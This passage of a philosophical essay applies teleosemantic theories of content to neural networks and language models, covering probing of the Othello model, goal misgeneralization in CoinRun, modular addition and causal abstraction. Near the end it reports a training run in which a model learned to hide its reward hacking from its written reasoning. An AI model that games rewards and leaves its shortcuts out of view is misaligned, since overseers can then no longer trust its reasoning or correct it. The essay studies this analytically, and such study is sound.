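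The theory is harder to apply to a network that no longer learns, as is the case for many after release. We would have to ask what would happen if training resumed, and the answer depends on the training. The state might come to indicate ducks if the network were trained on live ducks and decoys, but photographs don't show whether something quacks, so training on them might make the state indicate anything that looks like a duck. Buckner's definition refers to the system's environment, which could make photographs the relevant training data if the network receives nothing else, but then it would not be a mistake for the state to respond to a photograph of a decoy. The words "properly functioning" also need explaining. A fault could make a learning mechanism revise its states in the wrong direction, and a natural explanation of why this is wrong appeals to what earlier learning mechanisms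 did for the animals that had them. History would then still set a standard for the mechanism, though not directly for the state.

### How use begins

Selection may explain *which* content a state has, but Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that it doesn't explain how anything came to represent in the first place. Teleosemantic theories apply to states that some system already uses to guide action, so they assume the organised use whose origin needs explaining. Wu doesn't object to the notion of natural selection, which doesn't presuppose representation.

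Wu distinguishes representations from natural signs, such as smoke, and from activations that merely encode statistical patterns in a network's data. For Wu, a representation must also be directed at something, affect what the system does in a way that depends on what it is about, and be able to be wrong. The error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer.

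A teleosemantic theorist can reply that training created the network's use of node B. Before the update in the table, the network made no use of B. Afterwards, B affected the output, and this change can be explained without assuming that the network was already using B for anything. The same process could also give B's activation a function. Wu can answer that a weight of 0.2 shows only that B has an effect, not that the network uses B's activation as being about something. Moreover, the training code calculates the loss, and that code usually isn't running when someone later uses the network, so it is unclear whether the network's errors are failures by its own standards.

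This last requirement is strong. On Millikan's theory, a male hoverfly that chases a bird has failed even if he doesn't register the failure. Wu allows that there may be weaker kinds of representation without this feature, and Millikan's theory of animal signals was designed for those kinds. For them, B's history looks like at least the beginning of an explanation. B's influence on the output grows from nothing in small steps, so there may be no particular update at which B starts to represent.

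## What a model trained on text represents: from 2023

Even if training can give a network's states functions, those functions may concern only words. A language model trained only on text never encounters the things the text describes. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. Its replies may sound sensible, but Bender and Koller held that it could not learn what "coconut" means because it had only ever received signals.

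In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (posted in 2023, final version published in February 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this intuition is misleading and that some inner states of language models are about things outside language. Several of their critics accept that training selects inner states but disagree about what it selects them for.

### Two kinds of training

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token of a text into a vector (a list of numbers) and then calculates, in many steps, how probable each token in its vocabulary is to come next. In the first stage of training, *pre-training*, a program compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and adjusts the model's weights to make that token more probable. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. It is 0 when p is 1 and grows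 as p shrinks.

In an invented collection of texts, the words "The capital of Poland is" occur 1,000 times, followed by "Warsaw" 980 times and "Kraków" 20 times. A model that gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.98 and "Kraków" 0.02 has an average loss of about 0.10. With the two probabilities reversed, the average loss is about 3.83. The loss does not depend on which city is the capital. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that pre-training does nothing to discourage a false continuation if it is the most probable one.

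Developers then usually *fine-tune* a chatbot on ratings of its responses. In one common method, people compare pairs of responses by standards such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A second network learns to predict their preferences and gives each new response a single number as its reward. For problems in mathematics and programming, a computer can sometimes supply the reward by checking the answer.

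So the states that lead a model to answer "Warsaw" may have survived because of a pattern in text, what people believe about Poland, or Poland itself. These usually agree, so it is hard to tell which one the states are about. Williams imagines a case where they differ, in which the Polish government moves the capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears of it for a while. "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" is then false, but people still believe and write it. To simplify the case, we can suppose the move happened in secret before anyone collected the training text.

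### Information that arrives through other people

Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition requires a state to carry information about something in the world. A model is linked to Warsaw through the people who wrote about the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière think an indirect link is enough, since most of us know about quarks and ancient cities only through instruments, diagrams and books. They admit that a model, unlike us, depends on other people for everything. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* describes the link in terms of relations among words. If a model refers to anything, it does so because people who refer to things have left traces in language, and training has turned those traces into stable relations among numbers.

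According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), a model learns that "Paris" occurs with "France" and "capital", which is a pattern in language about the world rather than in the world itself. This is true, but the pattern may still carry information about France, just as the pattern of ink in a newspaper can carry information about a fire. The second condition, that training kept the model's states *because* they carried this information, is harder to meet.

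Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction a model's *proximate* function, and success at it is defined within language. But a model may also have an *ultimate* function, which it performs by predicting tokens. If raters reward factual accuracy, inner states that help produce true answers persist because of the information they carry. Producing true statements is then one of the model's functions, and a state that leads to a false statement misrepresents. The model can have this function without being right most of the time, just as a beaver's splash can have the function of signaling danger even if beavers sometimes splash when there is none.

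*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the opposite view of fine-tuning. It argues that all of training, including fine-tuning, teaches a model to predict tokens, so if the model has any implicit beliefs, they are about correlations between tokens. However, this describes what the model does, not why training kept the model's way of doing it. On Millikan's theory, a honeybee's dance is about nectar even though it consists entirely of movements on a comb.

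Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that fine-tuning could make the difference between having content and lacking it. He finds it odd that a fairly marginal procedure should matter that much, since OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote impressive text without it and beat earlier fine-tuned models on a range of tasks. This should seem less odd to a teleosemanticist, who holds that a state's function depends on why training kept it, not on how much it adds to performance. The robot in Shea's example acquired its target from a single stop at the charger. Fine-tuning has also become less marginal, and Coelho Mollo and Millière wrote in 2026 that models' abilities increasingly depend on it.

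### The Othello experiments

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that prediction alone can sometimes be enough. Each fact can be stated in many ways. If a collection of texts gives the capitals of 200 countries in 50 phrasings each, a model could store all 10,000 sentences, or just the 200 country-capital pairs and the 50 phrasings. The second method needs far less capacity and also works for combinations that were not in the training text. Training should therefore favour states that track what the text describes.

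Their main evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which players trap lines of each other's discs and flip them. In a 2023 paper, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same general type as a language model to predict the next move in a game. They gave it only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. The larger of their two training sets contained about 20 million games, generated by a program that picked legal moves at random. After training on this set, the model almost always predicted a legal move.

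The experimenters then trained *probes*, small separate networks, to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty from the model's activations. The best probes were wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. Simpler *linear* probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about a fifth of the time.

A probe may pick up information that the model never uses. To find out whether this model used it, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe read a different board, then checked which moves the model predicted. For example, Othello starts with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on d5 and e4. Suppose Black plays d3, which turns the disc on d4 black. White's legal moves are now c3, c5 and e3. If the disc on d5 were white, c5 would trap nothing and would be illegal, while d2 and f3 would become legal. So if the encoding of d5 is changed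 from black to white, a model that relies on the encoding should drop c5 and add d2 and f3. It cannot have copied this set of moves from a transcript, because no game reaches that position after one move. Li and colleagues found that the predictions did change to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it.

Neel Nanda and colleagues re-analysed the model later in 2023 and found that linear probes work very well if they sort the discs into "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The player to move changes every turn, so a white disc that counts as "mine" on one move counts as "yours" on the next. Nanda's team could flip a square from "yours" to "mine" by pushing the activations in a single direction, and the predicted moves again changed to match.

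This is good evidence that the model encodes the board and uses the encoding. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that training kept the encoding because it tracked the board and so improved the predictions. So if the model encodes d5 as "mine" when it is "yours", it has made an error, even if the move it predicts is legal.

But this board is an unusual thing to be right or wrong about. A program generated most of the games, so there were no physical discs, and the position is just what follows from the list of moves under the rules. One could say the encoding is about a complicated property of that list. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a more general objection, that models acquire such representations by predicting text and not through the embodied action, social participation or inquiry aimed at truth that some theories of meaning require.

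Othello also avoids a difficulty that affects ordinary text, because the rules of the game shape the transcripts directly, without depending on anyone's opinion. Sentences about Poland directly reflect what their writers believed, so the economical model would pair Poland with Warsaw even after the secret move. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are special because they have fixed pieces and clear rules, and they expect prediction alone to give states content only in limited domains.

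Grindrod objects that a model could learn to predict an elaborate invented language whose words stood for nothing. This shows that predicting text well does not guarantee content. But such a text would carry no information about the world, so a model trained on it would already fail the first condition.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick prompted GPT-3 with some colour names and the numerical codes screens use for them, and it then did well at giving codes for other names. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such examples can also give a model a temporary function, with a standard of success outside language. The weights don't change, so it is hard to see what the model has kept because it worked, though they cite research in which processing the examples resembles gradient descent.

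### Truth or the raters' beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses teleosemantics to reach a different conclusion. It argues that after pre-training, a model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects those states towards what people believe, as expressed in their writing and ratings. The paper also holds that a system can understand things without having states directed at the world, so it does not dismiss the models on these grounds.

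The argument about fine-tuning is strong. If raters judge answers about 200 capitals and are wrong only about Poland's, then states that track the raters' beliefs would explain all 200 rewards, while states that track the facts would explain 199. Occasional accidents don't count in Millikan's theory, but the reward for the wrong answer about Poland is not an accident. A frog gets no food from a pellet, whereas a model gets its full reward for any falsehood that the raters believe and loses it for any truth that they reject.

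Coelho Mollo and Millière could appeal to a longer history, which includes why developers keep using this kind of fine-tuning. They keep using it partly because it produces answers that people can act on, and an answer that names the wrong city doesn't help someone who needs to visit the Polish parliament. The procedure may therefore have the function of making answers true, and the model's states could derive their function from it, as the rat's aversion to soap derived its function from the rat's mechanism for avoiding poison. Showing that this applies to language models would require evidence that developers keep a procedure because its answers are true, and not just because customers like them.

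In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant uses theories of scientific models to conclude that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions that its makers have constructed. His conclusion is about the whole model, not the state behind a particular answer, but it also makes the standard depend on people. If the makers count "Warsaw" as the appropriate answer, the model is doing what it should when it gives that answer.

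In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, from a journal issue dated 2023 but published in 2026, Cojocariu (2023) accepts that training selects a model's states and that they mirror the world. He asks what training tests them against. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so the test comes from the same world that the detector is about. For a language model, the test comes from raters, who compare a sentence with their own beliefs and pass on a single number. On Cojocariu's view, the model only borrows the raters' connection with the world.

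He also points out that a frog's detector stops firing when the fly leaves, while a model's states don't follow changes in the world. If settlers took a model from Earth to Mars, it would still suggest stepping outside for fresh air. But this shows only that the model is out of date. A settler who slept through the journey might say the same thing, and we would call it a mistake about Mars.

The sheepdog case suggests that a state can have content of its own even when its test is borrowed from someone else. Cojocariu could reply that sheepdogs dealt with sheep throughout, while a model deals only with sentences. This seems to be his main objection, and it fits his wider view that organisms connect with the world through experience before they have any language. However, it makes direct contact a condition of content, which teleosemantic theories don't obviously require.

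### Which match explains the answers

Some of this disagreement is about mechanisms, and Williams describes how experiments could help. He considers structural correspondence, the kind of match Shea described between a rat's place cells and its surroundings. Researchers have found many such matches in language models. For example, the activations for "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" are similar to one another in roughly the way the colours are. But people's use of colour words may also mirror the colours, so the activations could match the colours only because they match how people use the words. Williams requires that a model's processing respond to the relations among its states, and that the match help explain its success.

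An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick may meet the first requirement. When a model answered "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital, certain layers added a particular vector to the activations. Adding the same vector in other cases turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", but it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

Testing the second requirement takes cases where the facts and the word patterns differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital. Williams proposes adjusting the activations to match either the real capitals or the common word pairs more closely, and comparing how much each adjustment improves the model's success. Success means giving probable answers if the model has had only pre-training, and true answers if raters have fine-tuned it for accuracy.

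In the nearest experiment that Williams discusses, Chen and colleagues (2023) pushed two models' activations for cities away from the values that fitted the cities' real latitudes and longitudes. The models became worse at naming the cities' countries. Williams objects that these models had learned only to predict text, so the experimenters should have measured probability, not truth. The experimenters also didn't try adjusting the activations to fit word patterns instead.

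The proposed test would distinguish facts from word patterns, but not from the raters' beliefs, since most raters can find out that Canberra is Australia's capital. Experimenters would need many questions on which the raters were wrong to distinguish facts from those beliefs.

A model may also represent the facts in order to predict a falsehood. To continue a text by someone who knows little geography, it might first represent a country's real capital and then output the name of another city, so a true internal state would lead to a false sentence.

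### Meaning that belongs to the language

Grindrod thinks that a language model's inner states probably lack the kind of content that thoughts have, but that its words are still meaningful. An ant whose trail in the sand happens to spell out a sentence has not used that sentence. A language model's relation to its words is less accidental, because it depends on how people have used those words.

He develops this with a distinction from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who used "producer" and "consumer" differently from Millikan. A producer of a naming practice has dealings with the thing named and can add to what the community says about it, while a consumer relies on what others have said. Everyone now alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and a language model is a consumer of every name it uses.

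Grindrod reaches a similar result through Millikan's account of language, on which a word's function comes from what it has done for speakers and hearers. If that function helps explain why a model produces the word, the model's use belongs to the same history and has the same meaning, whether or not the model's inner states already mean anything.

Grindrod's view easily explains why "Kraków is the capital of Poland" is false when a model produces it, since the model has used an English sentence that is false in English. But the same sentence would be false on a printed card, even though nothing has gone wrong inside the card. The view therefore leaves open whether anything has gone wrong in the model.

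### A false sentence about Warsaw

Suppose the model answers "Warsaw" after the secret move, while the raters still believe that Warsaw is the capital. Later the raters hear about the move to Kraków, but nobody has retrained the model and it gives the same answer. The answer is false both times, and the table shows whether the state that produced it is in error.

| View | What the state is about | While the raters believe "Warsaw" | After they hear about Kraków |
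|---|---|---|---|
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, with pre-training only | Which words occur together | Correct | Correct |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, after fine-tuning | What people believe | Correct | An error |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière, after fine-tuning for accuracy | Poland's capital | An error | An error |
| Williams | Capitals or word patterns, whichever match explains success | An error if it is capitals | The same |
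| Cojocariu | Nothing beyond language | No error about Poland | The same |
| Grindrod | Probably nothing, in the way a thought is about something | Neither correct nor in error | The same |

If fine-tuning makes a model's states about what people believe, the model can't be wrong when it repeats a belief that everyone shares. The same is true of a speaker on the crudest version of the community view, where an answer is correct if the community accepts it. We also have to choose which period's beliefs the states are about. If they are about what people believed during training, later news can't make them false.

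Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's contents may be "alien". Its training differs so much from human learning that its states may track features of the world for which people have no concept. The Othello model is a mild example. Experimenters first looked for black and white discs, but the model was tracking which discs belonged to the player about to move and which to the opponent. The right description may be much harder to find for a state behind an answer about Poland, and without one we can't say whether the state is in error.

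### Robots and automatic checkers

The raters' beliefs would matter less if something else decided whether a model had succeeded. Adding a camera is not enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of recordings of everything millions of people see, hear and do. Its data would be much richer than any text, but its task would still be to predict recordings. Giving the model a body may not help either. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and separate software moves a robot, but the robot's success or failure never changes the language model.

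Newer systems, such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, use one network trained to turn images and instructions into movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that this training can select states because they help a robot act successfully. If a state makes the gripper close three centimetres to the left of a cup, the robot will fail to pick it up, regardless of what anyone believes.

But this depends on what the training measures. Many robot models learn by copying recorded movements, often from robots under human control. The loss is then the distance between the model's movement and the recorded one, so the model's own failure to lift a cup doesn't change its weights. The people who made the recordings presumably kept the successful ones, so the cup still indirectly influences the training. Training on the results of the robot's own movements would give the cup a role much closer to that of the fly in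 the frog's history.

Automatic checking can also replace the raters. A program that adds 68 and 57 for itself will reward the answer 125 even if everyone at the company believes the sum is something else. If the program instead uses a list of answers that somebody typed in, a mistake in the list will reward a mistake by the model. When a program tests software, the model's states may come to track what passes the tests rather than what the software is for. Calculation also can't establish some facts, such as whether Poland has moved its capital.

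Arithmetic seems to be the best case for content that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But a checker can mark only finitely many sums during training, so its rewards will fit some version of quus as well as addition.

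## Telling a network's error from a different rule: experiments from 2022

A checker that marks finitely many sums leaves more than one rule open, and so do the training examples for a network small enough to work out by hand. The network has two inputs and one output. The first input is 1 if an object is round and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the object is red and 0 otherwise. The output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and both weights start at zero. Every training object is either round and red, with a target output of 1, or neither, with a target of 0.

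A round, red object makes both inputs 1, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. With squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, each weight rises from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.32 and 0.392, and gradually approaches 0.5. Objects with neither feature don't change the weights, because the output for them is 0 whatever the weights are. The trained network outputs 1 for round, red objects, 0 for objects with neither feature, and 0.5 for a round, green object.

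For the round, green object, the network should have answered 1 if it is supposed to detect round things and 0 if it is supposed to detect red things. If it is supposed to report what fraction of the two features is present, its answer of 0.5 is right. The examples are consistent with all three rules, because any two weights that add up to 1 fit them perfectly. If the weights had started at 0.6 and 0, they would have ended at 0.8 and 0.2, and the network would have answered 0.8 for the same object.

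Millikan's answer to the quoverfly doesn't settle this case, because colour contributed as much as shape to every correct answer of 1. A teleosemanticist could say that the network's function is to respond to the two features together, and that its history sets no standard for objects with only one of them, so 0.5 would be neither a mistake nor a correct report.

### The coin at the end of the level

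Larger networks have the same problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published at a conference in 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied it with a simple video game called CoinRun. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some results of a network's actions and adjusts the weights to make rewarded actions more likely. The network, or *agent*, starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. It earns a reward of 10 only by touching a coin, which also ends the round, and there are no other rewards.

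During training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. After training, the experimenters put it in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent's abilities carry over to the new levels, but it appears to pursue a different goal from the one rewarded in training.

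Counting coins is a poor way to identify the agent's goal. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels where the coin had been moved, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent often touched the coin in passing, much as Millikan's male hoverfly may face the right way because the wind has blown him round.

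Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is a real version of the case of the round, red objects. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape. Unlike the network with equal weights, the agent had a clear preference, but here too the reward had not favoured either feature over the other.

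The experimenters also considered other descriptions of what the CoinRun agent had learned, such as heading for the wall rather than simply to the right. To test this one, they built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times that the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This eliminates one alternative, and further experiments could eliminate others, but Kripke's sceptic could always suggest another.

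Langosco and colleagues also looked for a general way to tell an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that has stopped working. They generated paths across a small grid and compared how well each was explained by an agent heading for a particular square and by one without a goal. When a path led competently to the square where the goal used to be, the calculated probability that an agent with a goal had produced it was 0.9999. The probability was about 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting place changed.

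This captures part of the difference between a breakdown and a different rule. But a path to the goal's new position also scored 0.9999, so one has to look at the reward, not just the score, to tell which of the two competent agents is making a mistake. The experimenters acknowledge that the method is also hard to apply outside small grids, because it requires a list of possible goals and an estimate of each one's probability.

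### Adding or remembering

These were small networks playing simple games, and the models of 2026 can do far more. Another early case, *modular addition*, is closer to Kripke's example. In modular addition, numbers wrap round as they do on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 is 2. If we number the hours from 0 to 11, there are only 144 possible pairs of numbers to add. We can test the network on all of them, so we don't have to ask what it would do with numbers too long to read.

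A network trained on 48 of the sums could fit them by learning to add, or by storing the 48 answers and giving any answer at all to the other 96. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied how small networks learn this kind of addition. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) cite this work in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* as suggestive evidence that memorised solutions gradually give way to general methods. A blog post, *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, cites a further finding that similar networks can learn to do modular addition by different identifiable methods. These networks may still follow the same rule, just as houseflies and hoverflies share a rule but steer differently.

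Suppose the trained network gives 5 as the answer to 9 + 7, which should be 4, and gets the other 143 sums right. If 9 + 7 was among the training examples, the loss counted 5 as a failure. If it wasn't, training never rewarded or penalised any answer to that sum. One could still say that a single adding mechanism produces all the answers and has made an error here, as Shea said of the bees' code for distance. But a stored list would have done just as well on the 48 training examples, so those examples don't explain why the network has an adding mechanism.

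The rest of the training process may explain it. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that people and networks tend to learn solutions with short descriptions, and a method for adding may be shorter than a long list of answers. This gives simplicity a definite role in the network's history, which it did not have in Lewis's reply to Kripke's sceptic. However, a solution that is simple for a network may not be the one its designers intended. The agent in the maze chose colour, though someone could reasonably want an agent that follows shape.

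### Information, use and the possibility of error

Experimenters can examine a network's internal states as well as its answers. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suggests the model wrongly represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we need to know what it would mean for something inside the model to represent a word as a verb, and to do so wrongly.

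Harding divides the model into an earlier part, which turns each input into a list of activations, and a later part, which turns those activations into an answer. The candidate vehicle is the whole pattern of activations that the model produces over the inputs of a task, not a single neuron. The pattern represents a property, such as being a verb, if it meets three criteria:

- *information*: the activations carry information about the property;
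- *use*: the model uses this information to perform the task;
- *misrepresentation*: the activations for a particular input could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding offers these as building blocks that different theories of content can adapt, including those that emphasise a representation's producer and those that emphasise its consumer.

Researchers usually test for information with a probe, as in the Othello experiments. As *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains, the result depends on the probe and the examples used to train it, as well as on the model. A probe can be seen as estimating *mutual information*, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines as follows:

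- I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Here H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains when one knows Y.

For the network that learned about round, red objects, this measure gives no reason to prefer either shape or colour. If half of the training objects are round and red and half are neither, the output carries 1 bit of information about each feature. Suppose the network is then tested on objects that are round half of the time and, independently, red half of the time. An output of 1 or 0 settles both features, but half of the time the output is 0.5, which shows that the object has one of the features but not which one. The output therefore carries half a bit about each.

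A state can also carry plenty of information and be wrong. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who puts on prism glasses that flip what she sees and then reaches left for an object on her right. Her visual states carry as much information about where things are as before, because each position still produces its own state. We would naturally say that they misrepresent the object's position, but the amount of information they carry gives no basis for saying so.

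The results of searching a network for information are harder to interpret when the network is large. Landau and Keren discuss a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more accidental correlations between their activations and whatever property a researcher is looking for. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many reported similarities between different models disappeared.

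The test for use removes some of these accidents. Experimenters change the activations and see whether the answer changes to match, as it did with the Othello board. They can also change the input, which is simpler. The CoinRun agent had a second part, the *critic*, which estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images with and without a coin in view. The coin made no discernible difference, but being at the end of the level raised the estimate greatly. This is good evidence that the critic did not rely on the sight of the coin. But experimenters can't use the test to choose between features that a network does use. In the network with equal weights, removing either shape or colour lowers the answer from 1 to 0.5.

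Misrepresentation is the most important criterion for telling an error from a different rule. On Harding's account, an activation is incorrect if it leads the later part of the model to treat the input as having a property it lacks. For example, BERT's activations are incorrect if they lead its later layers to treat "waltzes" as a verb in a sentence where it is a noun. One could test whether this error explains why BERT rejects the sentence by changing the activations so that the later layers treat the word as a noun. If BERT then accepts the sentence, that supports the explanation.

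But this test depends on an assumed standard of success. Harding describes a task as a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is, and an activation is incorrect because the model's behaviour on the task is incorrect. For BERT, the measure comes from people's labels of sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Harding points out that models are often trained in two stages with different objectives, so it may be unclear which stage sets the standard. Theories of content also differ on what counts as an error when the model is working normally but its surroundings have changed, as with the moved coin. Harding notes that such cases usually don't count as misrepresentations on Neander's version of teleosemantics, and neither does the case of the healthy frog that snaps at a pellet.

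Yetman gives a different set of conditions. A system's internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman doesn't mention misrepresentation in these conditions or require the behaviour to succeed. Someone who lines up a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but is still using a map.

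This is correct about the map, though a teleosemanticist would add that it was a map before anyone misused it, because somebody made it to show where the streets are. Yetman's conditions might well show that some state in the CoinRun agent represents the rightward direction, but they were not designed to show whether running right past the coin is a mistake.

### Finding the vehicle and the algorithm

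Geiger and colleagues apply Harding's criteria to a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. A child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and has to say whether the two pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one.

A simple algorithm solves the task by checking whether the shapes match, checking whether the faces match, and comparing the two results. The second result seems to mean "these faces match" because it depends on the faces and the final answer depends on it. If someone changed this result from "different" to "same" while the shapes matched, the answer would change from no to yes.

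On their account, a network *implements* the algorithm if one can translate its activations into the algorithm's steps so that changing the activations has the same effects as changing the corresponding steps. They call this relation *causal abstraction*. In an earlier study of a trained network, Geiger and colleagues could not match the steps to sets of individual neurons. They succeeded after *rotating* the activations, which means describing them along different axes.

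An example with two neurons shows why this works. Let x record whether the shapes match and y whether the faces do. One neuron might have the activation (x + y)/√2 and the other (x − y)/√2. Neither neuron gives x by itself, but adding their activations and dividing by √2 does. To raise x by 1 without changing y, an experimenter would have to raise both activations by about 0.71. The vehicle that carries "the shapes match" is therefore a direction across the two neurons. This bears on the bank's reply to Lucie about the number in the middle of SmartCredit, because a single number may mean nothing by itself even though the network contains vehicles.

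The method has difficulty accounting for a network's mistakes. Suppose the network follows the three steps except that it treats one pair of different faces as a match. We would like to say that it has misrepresented those faces. But an algorithm with the same three steps plus an exception for that pair fits the network perfectly. By the strict definition, the network implements this second algorithm without error. This is the quus problem again, applied to the network's internal workings rather than its answers.

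Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that error is possible only if some less accurate descriptions can take priority over more accurate ones. They suggest two reasons for giving the simpler algorithm priority. A larger system might treat the odd answer as an error and tend to correct it, as in Buckner's theory, or the simpler algorithm might be a better guide to what the network will do next. Teleosemantics offers a third reason, which they don't discuss. The simpler algorithm might explain the successes that led training to keep these weights. That would be a good reason if the exception had raised the loss during training. If the odd pair of faces never appeared in training, the training history can't settle whether the network's answer is an error, just as it couldn't for 9 + 7.

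A still more general difficulty arises if nothing limits which translations are allowed. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under minimal assumptions, every network that solves a task then implements every algorithm for it. The translations required are enormously complicated, and the team found them hard to learn in practice. Many researchers accept only linear translations, such as rotations, but some networks seem to store information in ways that these would miss.

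Geiger and colleagues respond that an algorithm is worth attributing to a system if it helps predict what the system will do in new cases. They describe work by Huang and colleagues, who used only linear translations to find an algorithm inside a language model. Finding it helped predict the model's answers to variants of a task. For instance, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might switch from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

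A good prediction is useful evidence about which rule a model follows, but it does not yet provide a standard of correctness. If a child succeeds with shapes and faces but then fails with arrows, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that her inner state represents sameness only within a limited domain, and would explain the failure by a narrower rule. If her lessons were about sameness in general, a teleosemanticist might instead say that she has made a mistake.

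### A penalty on written reasoning

In the CoinRun experiments, the reward was the one the designers intended. In October 2026, Google described a case in which the signal itself was misdirected. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what a model wrote as it reasoned. Such shortcuts are a kind of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by means its designers didn't want.

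Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives further details in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and produced no model that Google released. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent, while words associated with it became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

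The second run is the best evidence that the penalty on the reasoning made the difference, though it is only one comparison between small runs. Google learned not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, because the model may just stop mentioning its shortcuts.

Applying teleosemantics to the case goes beyond what Google set out to show. A penalty on words about shortcuts can fall because the model takes fewer shortcuts or because it writes about them less. If training strengthened some state because it kept such words out of the reasoning, keeping them out is the state's function, and the state performs that function when the model takes a shortcut without mentioning it. The designers would call this a failure, although the training signal that actually reached the model rewarded it.

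It doesn't follow that the words changed their meaning. When the model does write that it is taking a shortcut, the sentence means what it means in English, for the reasons Grindrod gives. Leaving a sentence out is also different from writing a false one. Written reasoning is part of a model's output, as *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* points out, so it may not show how the model reached its answer. Experimenters would need to look at the activations to find out whether silent hacks involve an inner misrepresentation. If a probe found that the activations still distinguished shortcuts from honest solutions, and later layers used the distinction, the model's inner states could be accurate even though its written reasoning left out what they recorded.

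### Intention, signal and explanation

People who disagree about whether a network has made a mistake are often judging it by different standards. One standard is what the designers wanted, and another is the training signal that adjusted the weights. A selected-effect theory needs a third, which is whatever explains why the network's activity scored well on that signal.

| Case | What the designers wanted | The signal applied | What explains success in training |
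|---|---|---|---|
| The small network answers 0.5 for a round, green object | An error if they wanted round things | Gave no verdict on such objects | Shape and colour equally |
| The agent runs past the coin | A failure | A failure, because only the coin earns a reward | A failure if the explanation is reaching the coin, a success if it is moving right |
| The clock network answers 5 to 9 + 7, which was not in training | An error | Gave no verdict on this sum | An error if a mechanism for adding explains the other answers |
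| The model hacks without mentioning it | A failure | Better than hacking and mentioning it | The missing words helped to avoid the penalty |

The designers' standard is often the one people care about, as with Lucie's credit score, but it affects content only through the network's history. The training signal is easier to measure because it is a number in a program, but it covers only the cases that came up in training, unless one extends it by saying what reward a new case *would* have earned.

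The third standard also needs more evidence than the other two. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a formal method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a model's traits more common. A selected-effect theorist who says that training favoured a trait for one effect and not another needs measurements of this kind, although the method was not designed as a theory of content.

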